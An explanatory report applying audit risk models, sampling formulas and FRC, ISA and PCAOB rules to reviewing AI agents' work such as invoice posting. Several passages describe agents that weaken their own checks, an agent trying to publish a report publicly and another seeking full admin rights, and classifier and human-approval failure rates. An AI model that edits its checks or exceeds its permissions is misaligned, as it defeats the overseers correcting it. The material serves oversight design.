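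Checks can look better than they are when measured on natural errors, because their log records every error they caught, but a missed error is counted only if someone discovers it later. Suppose a full recheck finds a ninth, previously unnoticed faulty batch. Inherent risk rises to 9/20, or 45%, control risk rises to 5/9, or 56%, and the combined risk rises from 20% to 25%.

Rechecking work that passed automated checks can also improve those checks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) had AI agents from two model families recheck code patches that had passed their tests. The researchers added a new test for a confirmed error only if the faulty patch failed it and the known correct solution and every other patch not shown to be wrong passed it. In 172 cases, agents from both families judged a patch incorrect but had no working demonstration of the error, so the researchers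 left those patches undetermined. Rechecking an invoice is simpler because the reviewer can usually compare it with the original document.

### Planting errors on purpose

The company would need roughly 96 faulty batches to narrow the interval around 50% to about 10 percentage points either side. At eight faulty batches in every 20, that means processing 240 batches, which would take 20 years at one batch a month. The reviewer can get results much sooner by planting errors in copies of old batches whose correct postings are known and running the checks on those copies in a test ledger.

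Estimating control risk requires planted errors that total more than $150,000 in each copy. They should also resemble the agent's mistakes, because the catch rate for single errors can be misleading. If a batch contains $400,000 of unrelated errors and the checks remove 72% of them by value, the remaining $112,000 is below $150,000 and no longer material. But if the whole $400,000 comes from one misunderstood rule, and the checks catch either every instance or none, a 72% chance of catching them leaves a 28% chance that the full amount gets through.

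The mix of errors matters as well. Suppose the reviewer plants 150 errors and the checks catch 70 of them, or 47%.

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Share of the agent's natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate invoice | 50 | 48 | 96% | 10% |
| Wrong category | 50 | 20 | 40% | 30% |
| False delivery charge | 50 | 2 | 4% | 60% |

Weighting the catch rates by how often the agent actually makes each mistake gives 0.10 × 96% + 0.30 × 40% + 0.60 × 4%, or 24%. This is about half the rate from the raw count, because the checks are best at catching the rarest error.

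Planted errors can't reveal types of mistakes that nobody thought of. People may also plant obvious errors, such as an extra zero, that are easier to catch than an agent's plausible misreading. It therefore makes sense to plant errors in the same types and proportions as natural errors, which provides a larger sample. The reviewer should plant errors again whenever the checks change. Yang and colleagues found that some newer models caught more bugs overall but missed bugs that an older model had caught, with regressions of 8.9% in some cases.

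### The FRC's guidance on testing and review

Audit firms also have to decide how much a person still needs to check after the firm has tested one of its own AI tools. The FRC's March 2026 guidance is written for the firms' central technical teams, who build these tools and write the methods for using them.

The guidance mostly covers the risk that a tool's output is deficient. It also warns that auditors may misuse a good output. For example, a tool may summarise only the leases in a set of contracts, and an auditor may mistake this for a summary of everything important in them. The firm's method may also rely on a tool more than auditing standards permit.

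Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output in four ways, which correspond loosely to parts of the audit risk model.

| What the firm does | Examples in the guidance | Closest part of the audit risk model |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Splitting a task into steps; having a second model review the output | Inherent risk, or control risk where the design adds a check |
| Certification | Testing ordinary, unusual and known difficult cases before release | Evidence for estimating inherent and control risk |
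| Staff education and governance | Training; approved prompts; limits on when to use the tool | Inherent risk through better instructions, and detection risk through better review |
| Human review and oversight | Comparing the output with its sources; approving steps as the tool works | Detection risk |

The FRC treats these measures as partial substitutes. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and the firm has trained its staff, less extensive review may be appropriate. If auditors write their own prompts, the firm's central tests are a weaker guide to how the tool will perform in use, so more review may be appropriate. The extent of review depends on the risk left after the other measures, how well review could reduce it, and how much harm a missed deficiency would do to the audit. This reasoning is similar to the formula's, but it doesn't multiply the factors together.

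In one worked example, an audit firm uses a tool to summarise the minutes of a company's board meetings but still requires the auditor to read the minutes themselves. Because of that requirement, the firm can tolerate more errors when it tests the tool. The firm considers building a more complex system that might need less review, but doubts that current models would be consistent enough.

In the other example, a tool reads a company's sales contracts, scores each one for risk and selects the high-scoring ones for auditors to test. Nobody reviews the scores contract by contract, although the tool can refer uncertain cases to a person and the auditor considers whether the overall result makes sense. The firm therefore relies much more on its tests of the tool, which include contracts from different industries and some deliberately ambiguous ones. Auditors also have to watch for signs that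 low-scoring contracts are riskier than their scores suggest.

A firm may test a certified tool again after a significant update, a change of use, poor performance or the passage of time. Before certification is complete, a firm may release a tool to a few teams, who often carry out the usual procedures in full alongside it. A company with a new invoice agent could likewise carry out its usual checks in full on the agent's first few batches, which would also give it a record of natural errors.

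The guidance sets no minimum catch rate, sample size or number of acceptable errors. Firms use professional judgement to decide how much confidence they need, how to combine the four measures and where a person should step in. The FRC leaves these decisions to firms partly because many AI outputs are qualitative. It also says that a tool may cover every item in a population but give weaker evidence about each one than a traditional test would, and that it may be impossible to compare the two numerically. A firm may accept a higher risk of deficient output if using the tool still leaves the audit with less risk than the alternatives.

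Under the March guidance, two firms with identical test results could choose very different amounts of review. This flexibility is reasonable for summaries of board minutes, where people can disagree about what counts as an omission, but harder to justify for invoices, where a reviewer can count the errors that got through. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the FRC added guidance in November 2026 on staying independent while using AI and other technology.

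## Choosing what must be examined whatever its score

The reviewer of the invoice batch can accept a detection risk of 25%. That figure helps determine how many invoices to examine, but not which ones. Auditors base that choice only partly on their risk estimates. The standards require them to do specific work on the risks they rate highest, to treat certain fraud risks as high in almost every audit, and to do some direct testing of every material part of the accounts.

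### Significant risks

Under ISA 315, a significant risk is one near the top of the inherent risk spectrum, or one that another standard tells auditors to treat as significant. The UK version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), gives the example of a company negotiating to sell part of its business. The company may have to write down goodwill, the amount it paid for a business above the value of the separate assets. The write-down is a subjective estimate that managers may want to bias, and an error in it could be large.

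An unlikely error can also be a significant risk if it would be very large. Treating it as one makes up for a gap in the formula, which ignores how far an error exceeds the limit.

In the US, the PCAOB's *AS 2110* defines a significant risk as one that needs special audit consideration. Auditors have to consider whether the risk involves fraud, recent developments, complex or unusual transactions, a lot of judgment, or significant dealings with related parties, such as a company that a director owns.

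Auditors decide whether a risk is significant before they consider any controls. Otherwise, a strong control could keep a risk from being classed as significant, and nobody would be looking closely when the control failed. For the same reason, a change to a supplier's bank details should stay on a reviewer's list even if an AI reviewer has already approved it.

### Fraud in revenue and management override

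ISA 240 (Revised), the new international standard on fraud, applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. Auditors must treat every identified risk of material fraud as a significant risk.

Auditors must also presume that there is a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue, and work out which kinds of revenue it affects. A company can overstate revenue by recording sales early or inventing them, or understate it by moving sales into a later period. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which reproduces the international text, describes limited circumstances in which auditors may rebut the presumption. One example is a landlord with a single tenant, where the rent is stable, managers have no significant incentive to change the figure, and an independent firm does the accounting. An auditor who rebuts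 the presumption must document why. According to the IAASB's July 2025 fact sheet, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, the revision deliberately moves attention away from building a rebuttal.

The standard treats management override, in which managers get around the company's own controls, as a risk in every company because it can happen in unpredictable ways. A manager might, for example, order a false ledger entry. Auditors can't rebut this risk, so they must test ledger entries even when the managers seem honest. They have to ask the people who prepare the accounts about unusual entries, obtain evidence that the list of entries is complete, and select some entries from the end of the period. They also review earlier estimates for signs of bias and consider whether significant unusual transactions make business sense.

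An agent that can edit its own checks has some of the same power as a manager who can override controls. It could weaken a check without intending to deceive anyone. For example, it might raise the invoice amount that triggers AI review because the reviews were slowing it down. The check would still run and its log would look normal. To find such changes, the reviewer needs a complete record of edits to tests, rules and permissions. That record should come from the systems where the edits were made, since the agent's own summary could leave some out.

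### What auditors must do about a significant risk

Substantive procedures are auditors' direct tests of the accounts. Some compare a total with what the auditor expected, and others, called tests of details, examine individual items. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017) (Updated September 2025)* (2025) sets out how auditors must use substantive procedures for a significant risk. The table applies these requirements to a change of bank details.

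| Requirement for a significant risk | Equivalent for a change of bank details |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the design of the controls over the risk and confirm that the company uses them | Find out whether any automated check looks at bank details, and whether it is switched on |
| Perform substantive procedures designed for that risk | Call the supplier on a number the company had before the change |
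| Include tests of details if the auditor isn't relying on controls | Check individual changes as well as whether total payments look normal |
| Test any control the auditor relies on in the current period | Try the current version of the check on some false changes |

For controls over other risks, auditors can use test results from earlier audits if the control hasn't changed and they retest it at least once in every third audit. Three years would be far too long for an AI reviewer, because the supplier may replace the model within months. The FRC also requires a new test after any change that makes the old evidence less relevant, and a new model is such a change.

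### The minimum for low-risk balances

ISA 330 also requires some substantive procedures for every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low the auditor rates the risk. The FRC's example is a note to the accounts about executives' pay. An auditor may see no particular risk of a material error in it, but investors would still care if it were wrong.

The standard sets this minimum because auditors' risk assessments are judgments that may not identify every risk, and because controls have limits, including the possibility that managers override them. The minimum isn't very demanding, since auditors don't have to test every aspect of a balance, and comparing a total with an expected figure may be enough.

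The IAASB's August 2026 proposals would remove this requirement. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that the board wants auditors to rely on the more thorough risk assessment ISA 315 already requires. In exchange, ISA 315 would become stricter, and auditors would have to document more and step back to evaluate whether they had enough evidence for the assessed risks. The proposals would also let auditors rely on tests of controls alone for some risks, but never for a significant risk or one at the higher end of the spectrum. The rule on tests of details for significant risks would remain.

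The IAASB (2026) is also surveying investors, lenders and other users of accounts about items that are "material but not significant".

The case for removing the minimum is reasonable for auditors who have studied a company for years. It is weaker for a reviewer whose estimate of inherent risk comes from 20 batches and may be out of date after the next model update. A few random checks also take very little effort, and they are one of the few ways to discover that an area is wrongly rated safe.

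### Rules for agent work

A reviewer can adapt these rules by keeping a short list of actions to examine every time and a longer list of categories to examine unless there is a good reason not to, and by randomly sampling a minimum amount of everything else.

The actions on the short list are ones that could do serious harm in a single step, or could hide other errors.

| Always examined | In bookkeeping | In software |
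|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | Deleting the original invoices | Deleting a customer database |
| Outward-facing actions | Emailing a supplier to dispute a bill | Publishing code on a public site |
| Changes to permissions | Giving the agent the right to approve payments | Adding a key that opens a server |
| Moving money above a limit | Releasing a $200,000 payment | Renting $200,000 of computing |
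| Altering the checks | Raising the amount at which a second review starts | Editing a test that failed |

Reviewers need to examine irreversible and outward-facing actions before they happen. A financial auditor normally arrives after the transactions are complete, but a reviewer of agent work can often make the agent wait. Reviewers can check a batch of ledger entries afterward because someone can still correct them.

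The second list works like the presumption about revenue. It might include work by a new model, inputs that have caused trouble before, and any part of a task where the instructions were ambiguous. For each category, the reviewer examines some of the work for the kind of error expected there, or writes down why that isn't necessary. "Nothing went wrong last time" is a poor reason if the model has changed since. A better reason is that the whole category is too small to matter.

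The random minimum is drawn from work that has low risk scores and is on neither list. ISA 240 provides another reason to sample this work. It requires auditors to make some of their fraud procedures unpredictable, because people who know the usual tests can more easily hide things from auditors. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' suggestions include testing balances that aren't material, changing the sampling method and visiting sites unannounced.

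Predictable reviews can cause problems with agents even when nobody is concealing anything. Suppose a finance team keeps adjusting an agent's instructions until its work passes review. If the reviewer always looks at large invoices, the team will fix the errors in those but won't learn about errors in the small ones. After a few months the agent's review record will look excellent, even though the small invoices could have as many errors as before.

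### What the reviewer must examine in the invoice batch

The reviewer decides to examine every invoice above $150,000, the performance materiality. If the agent made up one of these invoices or posted it twice, that error alone would exceed that amount. Suppose the batch contains four such invoices, worth $1 million in total. The other 3,996 are worth $9 million, an average of about $2,250 each.

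The reviewer needs to look for large amounts in the original documents or the suppliers' statements as well as in the ledger, because sorting the ledger by amount and taking the top four entries can miss a large understatement. If the agent posted a $250,000 invoice as $25,000, the ledger would be wrong by $225,000, more than the overall materiality of $200,000, but the entry would be far from the top of the list.

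The reviewer also examines every change to a payee's bank details. Suppose the agent updates a supplier's record whenever an invoice shows a new account number, and did so 12 times in this batch. One forged invoice could redirect all later payments meant for that supplier. The PCAOB lists unauthorized changes to master files, the permanent records a system reuses, among the risks that auditors need to understand.

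A change of bank details has no dollar value, so a reviewer who selects invoices by size will never select it. Like an invoice posted to the wrong supplier, a fraudulent change leaves the budget totals correct but sends money to the wrong place. The reviewer should finish checking changes of bank details before the next payment run, even if the rest of the review takes longer.

Foreign-currency and scanned invoices go on the rebuttable list. If the batch has 15 foreign-currency invoices that total about $6,000 in both the ledger and the original documents, the reviewer can note that this is below the $10,000 clearly trivial threshold and leave them out. Leaving out the scanned invoices would be much harder to justify, since models make many of their mistakes on images.

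Finally, the reviewer sets a minimum of 20 invoices picked at random from the rest. The minimum matters when a batch's inherent and control risks multiply to less than the 5% target, because the formula alone would then require no examination. It doesn't affect this batch, because a detection risk of 25% requires a larger sample.

Checking twenty invoices is likely to reveal a badly wrong estimate but not a slightly wrong one. If 10% of the remaining invoices were wrong, the chance of picking at least one of them would be 88%, compared with only 18% if 1% were wrong.

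### Approval rules in products and law

Some agent products already sort actions in a similar way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that uses an AI classifier to decide whether the agent may take an action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project, because users can see and undo those edits. The classifier examines nearly everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and requests to outside services.

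The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. This is close to the short list above. The security rules block an agent from changing its own permission settings or switching off logging, and the rules on bypassing review block it from running a production deployment, which puts new code into live use. The main difference is that none of the groups mentions payments. A company that lets a similar agent handle invoices would need to add a rule for them.

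Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two incidents at the company in which the classifier blocked an agent's action. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing tried to use a role with full administrative control. A rule about the action itself caught both attempts. A risk score assigned at the start would probably have missed them, because neither task would have looked especially risky from its description.

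The classifier isn't reliable enough to replace a person for the most serious actions, and Anthropic doesn't consider it a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In a test, it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

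The product also goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. A reviewer of the invoice batch could similarly examine a supplier's invoices in full after the checks reject three of them.

Users also make their own exceptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches it off for work that touches other teams. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out.

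Official rules are less specific about which actions a person must approve. The FRC's March 2026 guidance on AI in audits leaves audit firms to decide where a person should step in. The EU's AI Act has one fixed rule. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Other high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them and override their output, but the act doesn't list the actions people must approve.

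### How carefully people approve requests

Requiring a person to approve an action is only useful if that person pays attention. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are for harmless commands that a careful user would also approve, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users do reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, although they may reject a plan only because they prefer another.

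An experiment by the company gives stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), and the testers stopped six of the 116 it missed.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who got through that many requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

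This is a company's study of its own product, published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people protecting their own files would probably be more careful. But even if they caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

The company found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Constant permission requests can therefore protect users less than a few well-chosen ones.

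For each of the 12 changes of bank details, the reviewer should record which number they called, who answered and what account details that person gave. This is slower than clicking an "approve" button, but a click would be weak evidence that anyone had checked the change, while the record is hard to complete without making the call.

### Keeping the list short

Mandatory lists tend to grow because someone adds a category after every incident and nobody wants to be responsible for removing one. Suppose the reviewer has four hours for the 16 items on the always-examined list, or 15 minutes each. If the list grows to 400 items and the time stays the same, each gets 36 seconds. Every item would still be marked as examined, so the people relying on the review might not notice the difference.

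The experiment with the testers supports this objection, and also suggests that the number of items a person sees matters more than the number of rules. A rule about deleting databases takes almost no attention if agents rarely try to delete one, but a rule about all shell commands could produce hundreds of requests a day.

Risk estimates are least reliable where the losses are largest. If an agent has a 1% chance per batch of causing a $5 million loss, a record of 20 batches has an 82% chance of containing no such event. The reviewer would probably see no sign of the risk, even though it costs the company an average of $50,000 per batch. A better scoring method wouldn't help much, because there would still be almost no past cases to learn from.

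This is a good argument for a mandatory list, but only for errors that are both rare and very harmful. If an error is common, the reviewer will see it in the records and can use the risk estimate to decide how much to check. If it is easy to correct, missing it once does little harm. Scanned invoices therefore belong on the rebuttable list, even though agents often misread them. Changes of bank details belong on the always-examined list, even if all 12 are genuine.

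A reviewer can keep the list short by limiting the items it produces, for example to 20 per batch. If a new category would push the total over that limit, the reviewer has to narrow another category, raise a dollar threshold, or stop the agent from taking that kind of action. In this batch, the finance team could remove the agent's permission to edit bank details and have it send each new account number to the payments team. The reviewer would then have no bank detail changes by the agent to examine and could spend three of the four hours on something else.

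## Calculating how much to examine

The reviewer needs two more formulas to turn the 25% detection risk into a number of invoices. The first divides detection risk between broad comparisons and detailed tests, and the second converts the risk left for detailed tests into a sample size.

### The expanded formula

In an appendix to its sampling standard, AS 2315, the PCAOB writes the audit risk model with four factors:

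AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AP is the risk that analytical procedures, and any other relevant direct tests, miss a material error that got past the controls. In an analytical procedure, an auditor compares a figure with an expected one, such as this year's rent with last year's. TD is the risk that a detailed test of individual items misses an error that got past the controls and the other tests. Multiplying AP by TD gives the detection risk in the simpler formula.

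Auditors solve this for TD:

TD = AR ÷ (IR × CR × AP)

The appendix includes a table of results for an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100%. These are some of its entries for TD:

| Control risk | AP = 30% | AP = 50% | AP = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | – | 50% |
| 30% | 55% | 33% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

A dash means that the other risks already multiply to 5% or less, so the detailed test may not be necessary.

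The PCAOB warns that this equation is "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors" affecting each risk. The equation also leaves out the risk that auditors miss errors in the items they examine. The AICPA's guide *Audit Sampling* (1992) calls the resulting TD "only a general indication" of an acceptable risk, useful mainly for comparing audit plans.

The reviewer sets AP at 100% for the invoice batch because there is no evidence that comparing each category's total with last year's would catch a material error. False delivery charges of $160,000 would raise the batch total by only 1.6%, which the comparison could easily miss. TD is therefore the full 25%.

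### From a risk to a number of invoices

Auditors often choose items by monetary-unit sampling, in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its value. Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed six large international firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015) and found that monetary-unit sampling was the dominant statistical method for detailed tests.

The sample size follows from a short calculation. Suppose the batch contains exactly $150,000 of invoices that the agent made up. Then 1.5% of the $10 million is false, and a dollar picked at random has a 98.5% chance of belonging to a genuine invoice. The chance that n random dollars all miss the false invoices is 0.985ⁿ, which is close to e^(−0.015n). Setting this equal to TD and solving for n gives:

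n = −ln(TD) × total value ÷ performance materiality

For the batch:

n = 1.386 × $10,000,000 ÷ $150,000 = 92.4, rounded up to 93

Auditors call −ln(TD) a reliability factor and usually look it up in a table. The AICPA's table gives 1.39 for a 25% risk, 2.31 for 10% and 3.00 for 5%.

To choose the invoices, the reviewer divides $10 million by 93 to get an interval of about $107,500. The reviewer picks a random starting point within the first interval, such as the 40,000th dollar, then adds up the invoices in order, stopping at that dollar, the 147,500th, the 255,000th and so on. The AICPA compares each selected dollar to a hook that snags the whole invoice containing it. A $2,500 invoice has about a 2.3% chance of selection and a $25,000 invoice about 23%. Any invoice at least as large as the interval is certain to be selected.

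The four invoices above $150,000, which the reviewer has already decided to examine, together contain nine or ten of the selected dollars, so the 93 selections fall in about 88 different invoices. Reviewing these invoices at five minutes each takes a little over seven hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole batch.

Choosing by value helps a lot when the errors are in large invoices. If the $150,000 error is six false invoices for $25,000 each, a sample of 93 invoices, each equally likely to be picked, would include at least one of them only 13% of the time. Monetary-unit sampling would include one at least 75% of the time. If the error is instead 60 false invoices for $2,500 each, the two methods are about equally likely to include one.

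The calculation assumes that the full amount of each false invoice is wrong, which is the hardest case to detect. Smaller errors have to affect more invoices to add up to $150,000, so the sample is more likely to include an affected invoice. If every invoice has a false $40 delivery charge, the reviewer will see it on the first invoice.

Monetary-unit sampling is much weaker at finding understatements. A $25,000 invoice posted as $2,500 is a tenth as likely to be selected as it should be, and an invoice posted as zero can never be selected. The reviewer can look for understatements by drawing a second sample from the suppliers' statements. Credit notes, which have negative amounts, need a separate test.

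A sample of 93 is also large enough only if the reviewer finds no errors in it. Under the AICPA's method, an auditor who expects some error multiplies the expected amount by an expansion factor, which is 1.25 for a 25% risk, and subtracts the result from performance materiality. If the reviewer expects $30,000 of harmless error, that leaves $112,500, and the sample rises to 124.

### How much uncertain estimates matter

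That 25% is based on estimates from only 20 batches. Inherent risk was estimated at 40% (95% confidence interval 19% to 64%) and control risk at 50% (16% to 84%). The table shows how the sample changes if the reviewer uses more cautious figures.

| Assumption | Inherent risk | Control risk | TD | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 40% | 50% | 25% | 93 |
| Upper ends of both intervals | 64% | 84% | 9.3% | 159 |
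| Both at maximum | 100% | 100% | 5% | 200 |

At the lower ends of both intervals, the two risks multiply to 3%, and the formula requires no sample. The same 20 batches are therefore compatible with anything from no checking to 159 selections. The two estimates are unlikely to both be that far off in the same direction, but estimating the combined risk directly narrows the range only a little. Four of the 20 batches were still materially wrong after the checks, and the interval for that rate, about 6% to 44%, gives samples of roughly 10 to 145.

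Even so, a bad estimate has a limited effect on the sample size because the formula uses the logarithm of TD. Each doubling of the combined risk adds 46 selections, whether the risk rises from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. Performance materiality has a stronger effect, because lowering it by only a third, from $150,000 to $100,000, also adds 46 selections.

Assuming the worst about both the agent and its checks adds 107 selections, or about nine hours of work. For a single batch, that is much less work than collecting enough records to make the estimates precise. But a company that posts a batch every week would spend about 460 extra hours a year, so better estimates could be worth the effort.

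Auditors have the same problem, and they have less data to work with. The AICPA suggests a control risk of between 20% and 70% when an auditor can place "moderate" reliance on controls. With inherent risk at the maximum, sample sizes for this batch range from 93 to 176 across those values, so two auditors who both rate their reliance as "moderate" could choose samples that differ by 83 items.

The policies of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed also allow a wide range of sample sizes. The firms set the confidence level, which is 100% minus TD, from 30% to 96%, depending on the risk and the evidence from other tests. For the invoice batch, a 30% level would give a sample of 24, and a 96% level would give a sample of 215. In practice, the firms' samples for detailed tests ranged from 1 to 200 items, and most were between 10 and 100.

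### Dividing the work among several batches

Suppose the reviewer has three $10 million batches from different agents, each with the same $150,000 limit. Batch A is the familiar one. Batch B comes from a new agent with no record, so its inherent risk is 100%. Batch C comes from an agent with a good record and strict checks. The formula gives samples of 93, 154 and zero, or 247 in total. The table compares this allocation with an even split of the same total.

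| Batch | Inherent risk | Control risk | Sample by risk | Audit risk | Even split | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 93 | 5% | 82 | 5.8% |
| B | 100% | 50% | 154 | 5% | 82 | 14.6% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 0 | 5% | 83 | 1.4% |

If the estimates are right, a reviewer who handles 100 sets like this would accept about 15 materially wrong batches when dividing the work by risk, and about 22 when dividing it evenly. No other way of dividing the 247 selections does noticeably better than dividing them by risk. Each extra selection removes a fixed share of its batch's remaining risk, so moving selections from safer batches to riskier ones helps until the remaining risks are equal.

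The weak point of this plan is the sample size of zero for batch C. Suppose the estimates for batch C also come from 20 batches, of which four were faulty and one of those got past the checks. The combined risk is 1 in 20, or 5%, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 25%. Without a sample to reduce that risk, the reviewer could be accepting an audit risk of about 25% while recording it as 5%.

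A sample size of zero also produces no new evidence. If a model update doubles the agent's error rate, nobody reviews the batches that would reveal the increase, and the agent keeps its good record until an error causes visible harm.

People with a reason to cheat can exploit the gap. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* points out that managers can deliberately misstate the accounts that auditors consider safe. If auditors overlook this, errors in those accounts could be much more common than they expect. A supplier who knows that nobody checks batch C could likewise send false invoices to that agent.

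If the reviewer moves ten selections from each of the other two batches to batch C, raising it from zero to the minimum of 20, the expected number of bad batches accepted per 100 sets rises only from 14.9 to 15.2. This gives the reviewer some protection if the estimate for batch C is wrong. Most of the six audit firms also set a minimum for small populations, such as 5 or 10 items, and one required at least 25 when testing the revenue of listed companies.

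### Sampling actions, files and claims

When an agent's work has no dollar value, the reviewer can count actions, files or claims instead. The limit becomes a tolerable rate, the largest share of items that could be materially wrong without making the whole work unacceptable. The sample size is:

n = −ln(TD) ÷ tolerable rate

Suppose an agent writes a market report containing 400 factual claims, and the user can tolerate up to 2% of them being materially wrong. With a TD of 25%, the reviewer checks 1.386 ÷ 0.02 claims, rounded up to 70. The exact figure is 64, because with each sound claim the reviewer checks, any wrong claims make up a larger share of those left. The simpler formula therefore has the reviewer check slightly more claims than necessary.

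This count gives every claim the same importance. A reviewer who knows which claims the main conclusion depends on should check all of those and sample the rest. The reviewer can also weight items by something other than dollars, such as the number of other files that use a piece of code. A function that 200 files use would then be 200 times as likely to be selected as one that a single file uses.

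The reviewer should also pick claims from the whole report instead of checking every claim in a few chapters. Lonkar (2026) notes in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that pages from one document or invoices from one supplier aren't necessarily independent. Likewise, checking seventy claims that an agent took from two sources mostly shows whether the agent read those two sources correctly.

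Sampling works badly for rare but serious errors. If one harmful action in 1,000 would be unacceptable, the reviewer would have to examine 1,386 actions for a TD of 25% and about 3,000 for a TD of 5%. It is usually easier to search the log for actions of that kind and examine them all.

Dividing the items into groups, which auditors call stratifying, helps when errors in one group matter more or are more likely. The PCAOB says this can also reduce the sample size needed, and suggests grouping items by value or by the controls that apply to them. Monetary-unit sampling already favours large items, but a reviewer sampling files has to group them deliberately. Suppose an agent edits 1,200 files, 60 of which handle payments, and five of those 60 contain serious errors. A random sample of 70 files has a 26% chance of including at least one of the five. If the reviewer instead takes 30 files from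 the payment group and 40 from the rest, the chance rises to 97%.

As a result, the reviewer examines fewer of the other 1,140 files. If 2% of them are faulty, the chance of finding at least one of the faulty files falls from about 74% to 55%. Stratifying into many small groups makes this worse, because a reviewer who wants the same assurance about each of five groups needs nearly five full samples.

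A reviewer can sometimes save time by checking in stages. The AICPA gives a four-stage plan for testing a control, with a tolerable failure rate of 5% and a 10% risk of wrongly relying on the control. The auditor examines 50 items and accepts the control if none of them fails. After one to three failures, the auditor examines another 51 items, and may continue up to a total of 203. If there are four failures at any stage, the auditor stops testing and relies less on the control. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the auditor examines 65 items on average, compared with 77 for a fixed sample. The reviewer has to set the stages in advance, because someone who keeps adding items until the result looks good will accept too much bad work.

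### Choosing checks by expected loss

Auditors use a sample mainly to decide whether the work as a whole is good enough. A reviewer may also want to find and correct as many errors as possible, which calls for a different sample. *The Four Roles of Sampling in Auditing* (Ijiri and Kaplan, 1969) illustrates this with 10,000 customer accounts. Half have high balances and half low, and half are four times as likely to contain an error as the others. The best way to divide 300 checks among these accounts depends on the auditor's aim.

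| Aim | Where the 300 checks go |
|---|---|
| Representative: estimate the share of accounts in error | 200 to error-prone accounts, 100 to the others |
| Corrective: find as many errors as possible | All to error-prone accounts |
| Protective: verify as much value as possible | All to high balances |
| Preventive: keep people from predicting the checks | At random across all accounts |

They thought that auditors in practice pursue all four aims at once, and that nobody had worked out how to weigh them. Monetary-unit sampling serves the representative and protective aims but does little for the corrective one, because it doesn't take into account any signs that an invoice is wrong.

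A corrective reviewer can choose checks by expected loss. Checking an item is worthwhile if:

chance of error × loss from the error × chance that the reviewer fixes it > cost of the check

Lonkar proposes a rule of this kind for deciding which financial documents a person should review, but does not test it on data. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of agents used by companies, the reliability a company could reach depended more on the assumed success rate of its reviewers than on the agents' ability.

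The two approaches can give very different answers for the invoice batch. Suppose 1% of invoices are wrong, a check costs $5 of the reviewer's time, and the reviewer fixes every error found. If the payments team pays whatever the ledger shows and can't recover the money, checking any invoice above $500 is worthwhile. Checking the whole batch would cost about $20,000 and prevent an expected loss of $100,000. But $100,000 of error is below performance materiality, so the batch could be accurate enough for the budget without those checks. If the director uses the ledger only for the budget, one misposted $2,500 invoice costs the company almost nothing, so most invoices wouldn't be worth checking.

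When time is limited, the reviewer can rank items by the expected loss that each hour of checking would prevent. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ranking on 720 AI answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers contained planted errors. The ranking multiplied the estimated chance that an answer was wrong by the severity of the suspected error and how easy it would be to fix from the available evidence. The paper compared this with a ranking based only on the estimated chance of error.

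When there was time to review 144 answers, almost all the answers that each ranking selected were wrong. But the risk-only ranking selected about 43 errors that could be fixed directly from the evidence, while the combined ranking selected about 102 because it favoured simple mistakes such as wrong numbers. In one run broken down by type of error, the combined ranking did not select any of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence. Weighted by severity, the errors it left unreviewed were worse than those left by the risk-only ranking.

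That trade-off may be sensible for someone who corrects answers before users see them, but it is a poor one for someone deciding whether to accept the work, because an error that is hard to fix can be a good reason to send everything back. The experiment also gave each type of error a fixed score for how easy it was to fix, so it doesn't show that a reviewer could judge ease of fixing reliably.

Another method estimates how much a person's input would improve each decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compared this method with a ranking that ignored what the person could add. The method did better in one setting, led or tied at most budgets in another, and had no consistent advantage in a third, which the researchers had designed as one where the method shouldn't help.

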